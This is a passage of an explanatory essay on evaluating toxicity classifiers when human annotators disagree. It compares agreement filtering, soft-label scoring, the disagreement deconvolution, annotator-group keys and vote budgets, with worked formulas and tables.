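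The closest before-and-after comparison concerns training data. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) used a dataset in which between 5% and 20% of the examples about each identity group were toxic. It added toxic examples, made by replacing words in existing ones, until the toxic shares for different groups within race, gender and religion differed by less than two percentage points. All three models trained on the new data flagged more posts and had a lower overall ROC AUC, but their AUC differed less between groups. Because the models themselves changed, the result doesn't show how the same rebalancing of a test set would affect the measured fairness of a fixed model.

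## Ways to keep contested posts in a test set

Without an agreement filter, a test set's builder has to score models on posts that have no settled answer. Several methods do this, but each needs more votes, takes more effort or makes the results harder to read. Whether they are worth using depends on how strong the reasons for filtering are.

### The arguments for and against filtering

Contested posts do little to show which of two models is better, because their labels are unreliable. Suppose a post's majority label matches the view of most people with probability c, and a model matches that view with probability a. If the label and the model go wrong independently, then

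expected accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

The second term covers posts on which the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. For Leonardelli and colleagues' three-to-two tweets, c was estimated at about 0.66. A model that is correct on 90% of these tweets would score 63%, and one that is correct on 80% would score 60%. On unanimous tweets, where c is about 0.99, the same models would score 89% and 79%. This wider gap means that a filtered set can separate models with fewer posts.

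Clear cases also matter in a diagnostic test such as HateCheck, where each failure should point to a particular fault in the model. If people disagree about whether a sentence is hateful, a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of such a fault.

A filter also gives every item one reference answer. For *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of how language models assign responsibility and blame. They kept only the questions that two psychology experts answered the same way, so that they could score exact matches without forcing the experts to agree on ambiguous cases.

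The main objection to filtering, from Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, is that a deployed system cannot identify in advance which posts people would disagree about, so it will classify them along with everything else. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, add that filtering hides opinions that the system's users still hold. Even a system that passes doubtful posts to human moderators needs contested posts in its test set, because otherwise nobody can check whether it passes on the right ones.

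Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also argue that disagreement is not human error, because annotators agree unanimously on many other tweets and the paper's classifier did worse on contested ones. Neither fact rules out error. Careful people can agree on easy tweets and make mistakes on hard ones, and wrong labels would also lower a classifier's score. But the objection about deployment holds whatever causes the disagreement.

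### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two aims a labelling project can have. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a fixed policy, such as a platform's rules, whatever they think of it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions.

Under a fixed policy, a split vote signals an error, either because someone misapplied the policy or because the policy is unclear. A builder can fix this by checking the post against the policy or by rewriting the policy. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators apply Twitter's rules and discussed the tweets that had no majority. Dropping such posts takes less work and does little harm if the errors are random. But if annotators split mostly where the policy is hard to apply, dropping those posts removes the ones that best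 test whether a model can apply it.

When annotators give opinions, a split vote shows that people disagree about a post, and filtering for agreement discards that information. A builder may still want a filtered subset for diagnosis, but a score on that subset doesn't measure performance on the whole range of posts.

Real projects often fall between the two. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of one Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts, although moderators are supposed to enforce shared rules. They also cite a hate speech study in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve agreement. A test set builder who writes a policy can't assume that all the remaining disagreement is error.

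Keeping every post isn't enough if the label hides the disagreement. According to Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, the builders of the SemEval 2017 sentiment set discarded no tweets. When fewer than three of five annotators agreed, the builders averaged the votes on a scale from −2 to 2. A tweet with two "strongly positive" votes, two "strongly negative" and one "neutral" would therefore be labelled neutral, which is probably the least accurate label for it.

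### Scores by agreement level

The simplest alternative to filtering is to publish the score on the full set and a score for each level of agreement, as Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommend. This requires only the individual annotators' votes, and readers can still find the filtered score. For GPT-4o on Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets, a paper would report 80% accuracy overall, then 94%, 81% and 60% from the highest level of agreement to the lowest.

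These breakdowns can mislead when they compare a model with people. Suppose two annotators label posts as toxic or not, and a researcher selects the posts on which they disagree. Their agreement on those posts is zero by construction. A model, or a third person, must match one of the two annotators on each post, so its agreement with them averages 50%. The model then seems to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

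He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in real data on software tasks. Three people had rated how well short summaries described code. On summaries where all three ratings differed, human agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the middle rating reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and used the other two to pick the contested summaries. That person appeared to beat human agreement by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

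One remedy is to have one group of people choose the contested items and another group score them. He and colleagues did this with commit messages (developers' notes on changes to code), which had six ratings each. GPT-4's apparent lead on contested messages fell from 0.24 to 0.03, partly because they also used a fairer human baseline. Few toxicity sets have six votes per post. Using the same people for both tasks matters less when a paper compares models only with each other, because none of the models' answers decided which posts counted as contested.

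For readers who want a single number, He and colleagues propose a score that sets random answers at 0 and human agreement at 1, and gives more weight to items on which people agree more closely. On one criterion, contested messages made up 50% of the items but only 17% of the weight. Because this weighting acts as a mild agreement filter, the score should appear alongside the breakdown, not replace it.

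### A class for complicated posts

A test set can also have a separate label for posts that annotators disagree on. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues used a fourth class, "complicated", which held 615 of the McGill tweets.

Their classifier reached an F1 of only 0.163 on the "complicated" class. It found about 85 of the 615 complicated tweets (recall 0.138), and about four in five of the tweets it labeled complicated belonged to other classes (precision 0.199). Labeling tweets complicated at random, at the class's true rate, would give an F1 of about 0.09. Most of the missed tweets presumably looked like ordinary ones, since the classifier's most common label was "objective".

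A current language model might do better than the simple 2018 classifier, but part of the difficulty comes from the class itself, which mixes tweets that express two feelings with tweets that are vague or confusing. The only unanimous example expressed two feelings: its writer found the iPhone 6s too big and awkward but liked it anyway. When the team tried using complicated tweets as test questions for annotators, some of the best annotators protested.

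Chance also affects which posts end up in the class. With two ordinary labels and five votes, a builder might label every three-to-two post "complicated". A post that divides the population evenly would split this way only 62% of the time, and a post that 80% of the population would label the same way would still do so 26% of the time. No model could reliably predict this class from the text.

Some current safety classifiers still use a middle class. Qwen3Guard, a family of models that screen text for language models, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. A middle class is useful if it leads to a different action, such as sending the post to a moderator. If the platform must keep or remove each post immediately, it still has to decide what to do with posts in the middle class.

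### Scoring against vote shares

A builder who keeps soft labels can measure how far a model's probabilities are from them, for example with the Brier score (the squared gap) that Ruiz and colleagues used. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two distributions through their entropy H, a measure of uncertainty:

divergence = H(average of the two) − ½ [H(annotators) + H(model)]

For both measures, 0 is a perfect score. Suppose three of five annotators called a post offensive, so the soft label is 0.6. The table shows how different answers would score, with entropy in bits.

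| Model's probability of "offensive" | Against the majority label | Brier score | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Right | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | Right | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.0 | Wrong | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A model that outputs 0.4 is wrong by the majority label but much closer to the annotators' vote split than one that outputs 1.0. This seems fair when one changed vote would have reversed the label.

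Five votes give only a rough estimate of the population's vote share p, and this affects the score. If a model gives probability q and a post has n independent votes, then

expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

At p = 0.6, even a model that predicts the true vote share exactly will have an average Brier score of 0.048 with five votes and 0.08 with three. The extra term is the same for every model, so comparisons are fair within one test set but not between test sets with different numbers of votes. Some papers also compute the Brier score against each individual vote, which would add 0.24 to every row of the table, so researchers need to report which version they use.

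Ruiz and colleagues estimated probabilities from five runs per language model, so the estimates could only be multiples of 0.2. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident, so that repeated runs vary too little. If so, a poor Brier score may partly reflect how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

Soft labels can also be converted to yes-or-no labels to calculate a conventional score such as F1. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish safety classifier on the share of volunteers who put each text in a category, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. To calculate F1, they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters had put it there. This keeps contested texts in the test set but labels some of them against the majority. For example, a text that four of seven people called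 hateful (57%) counts as not hateful.

Gordon and colleagues have a more basic objection to soft-label scores. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Even if a model perfectly predicts that 60% of people find a comment toxic, the other 40% would still disagree with removing it.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues estimate the share of people who would agree with a model's decision. They try to count only each person's stable opinion, meaning the label that person would give most often if they saw the same post many times. The method needs individual votes and, ideally, some posts that the same person labelled twice.

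Let f be the chance that a vote differs from the person's stable opinion. Two votes by the same person on the same post will then differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few people label the same post repeatedly, so the researchers pool posts with similar vote shares. In the Jigsaw toxicity data, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic. For these comments, f is about 0.18.

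The next step removes the estimated slips from the vote share s:

adjusted share = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

The adjustment moves a comment with six toxic votes and four non-toxic ones from 60% toxic to about 65%. The paper's worked example sets aside 18% of the votes as mistakes and divides the rest in almost the same ratio. The researchers then draw ten labels for each comment from the adjusted shares and score the model's single answer against all ten. A model that labels this comment toxic gets about 65% of the credit.

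The paper's headline drop in ROC AUC on the Jigsaw task, from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 on the usual labels, while 0.73 is the adjusted score of a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority label. For one real model tested on both sets of labels, ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and recall from 0.83 to 0.50, while precision barely changed.

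Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's score as the highest that any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it cannot rank a comment that everyone finds toxic above one that 55% find toxic. A model that ranked comments by vote share would score higher than 0.73.

The result also depends on how the researchers estimate slips. When they inferred f from patterns in who votes alike, without using repeated labels, the oracle's score rose to 0.81, compared with 0.70 without any correction. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, the method closed about 36% of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the value based on people's most frequent labels.

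The correction can discard real minority opinions. If f is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the method treats all the minority votes as slips, as a majority label does. It also gives a model no credit for an answer that an annotator would have accepted as a second choice.

A low adjusted score may reflect the task more than the model, since no single decision can satisfy people who firmly disagree. The oracle did much better at identifying word meanings, with an adjusted accuracy of 99.7%. Gordon and colleagues suggest running the check on a pilot of about 1,000 examples before paying for a full dataset. A builder who gets a poor result could then narrow the question or plan for human review.

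### Scores by annotator group

If annotators from different groups tend to label posts differently, the test set's builder can make a separate answer key for each group and score the same predictions against each key. Suppose three annotators from one group call a post harmless and two from another call it toxic. A model that labels the post harmless is right by the first group's key and wrong by the second's. Over the whole test set, the difference between the two scores shows which group's judgments the model matches better.

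Many datasets identify annotators only by anonymous numbers. For such datasets, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate kappa for each pair of annotators on the posts that both labelled, group annotators who tend to agree, and take a majority label within each group. In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment set, this method divided 11 annotators into groups of three, three and five.

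Belay and colleagues use the groups to train models but still test them against the overall majority label. Using the groups for scoring would take many more votes. If three annotators chosen at random from the 11 labelled each tweet, all three groups would have a vote on only 27% of the tweets. Groups formed from voting patterns will also look different because the method sorts annotators by their votes, and they may not correspond to any social group.

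Using recorded demographics avoids this circularity, but group membership explains only part of how annotators vote. Most posts also have no votes from small groups unless the builder deliberately recruits annotators from them.

### More votes per post

All these methods work better with more votes, and votes cost money. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more votes per item. Its simulation adapts one from *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which found that disagreement among raters strongly affects significance tests comparing two systems.

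The simulation gives each item a set of vote shares, drawn from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. Simulated annotators and model A draw their answers from those shares. Model B does the same but with added random noise, so A is better by construction. The researchers then check whether A's advantage is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a test set of a given size. They try budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes, with between 1 and 500 votes per item.

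For each of the five datasets, 1,000 votes or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten votes per item and therefore fewer than 100 items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the common three to five raters per item are often too few. They advise adding items if the aim is to match the majority vote, and raters if it is to capture the range of opinion.

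The original study treated every vote as independent. In practice the same person labels many posts, so one strict annotator can shift a whole batch. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real annotators together with their votes. The next table gives its results for a toxicity dataset in which the same people labelled batches of 20 comments. The noise changes 30% of the worse model's answers.

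| Metric | Votes needed if annotators are not tracked | Votes needed if they are tracked | Best number of votes per comment (tracked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| F1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average error in vote shares | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 500 | 1,000 | 10 |

The toxicity results fit Korn and Welty's advice. Results from a set of rated chatbot conversations fit it less well, since accuracy there needed 5,000 votes and worked best with 40 votes per conversation.

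Other studies give mixed evidence on whether to collect more ratings per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. The second result compares one rating per document with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from 20.

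I would be cautious about applying the small budgets to a toxicity benchmark.

At 20 votes per comment, 1,000 votes cover 50 comments. If 4% of comments are toxic, only two of the 50 will be toxic, which is far too few to measure recall. The simulated models also answer each item as many times as the annotators do, whereas a real detector usually answers once.

A cheaper approach is to buy extra votes only where the first few annotators disagree, which is why the Jigsaw data have between four and ten votes per comment. This misses some contested posts because the first annotators happen to agree on them. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, four annotators will all agree on it 25% of the time, and the comment will never get the extra votes.

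### What a benchmark paper should publish

The most useful thing to publish is every annotator's vote on every post, including posts the builder dropped, with an anonymous ID for each annotator. Readers can then apply any of the methods above or a filter of their own. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues released their votes and urged others to do the same.

A paper should also state the number of votes per post, the agreement threshold and what happened to ties. Wróbel and colleagues give their 60% threshold, the average number of ratings and the share of texts in each category. They leave out agreement statistics because, in their view, these assume a single correct label. Readers still need to know how many texts lie close to the threshold, and a count of texts at each vote share would show this without that assumption.

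Tables of counts before and after each step, like those Yu and colleagues publish, show how a filter changed the sample. Their filter removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions, including 11% of those based on constructed scenarios and 17% of those based on real stories from Reddit. The next table gives the counts for questions about blame in the constructed scenarios. The "medium" count before filtering is calculated from the total.

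| Level of blame | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| None | 612 | 592 | 3% |

The filter removed a quarter of the "medium" questions but few of those at either end, which the overall figure of 13% does not show. Questions on which the experts disagreed have no agreed label, so a table like this also needs a note on which label the "before" column uses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such counts cannot recover the disagreements themselves, so the raw votes matter more.

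For a rebalanced set, the paper should give the class shares before and after rebalancing, and the target prevalence, which is the share of toxic posts the builder expects in use. If the builder chose posts by keyword or classifier score, readers also need the size of each group in the original pool. For a balanced set meant for a platform where 1% of posts are toxic, the builder could then report precision at both 1% and 50% prevalence, which was 0.08 and 0.89 for the example detector.
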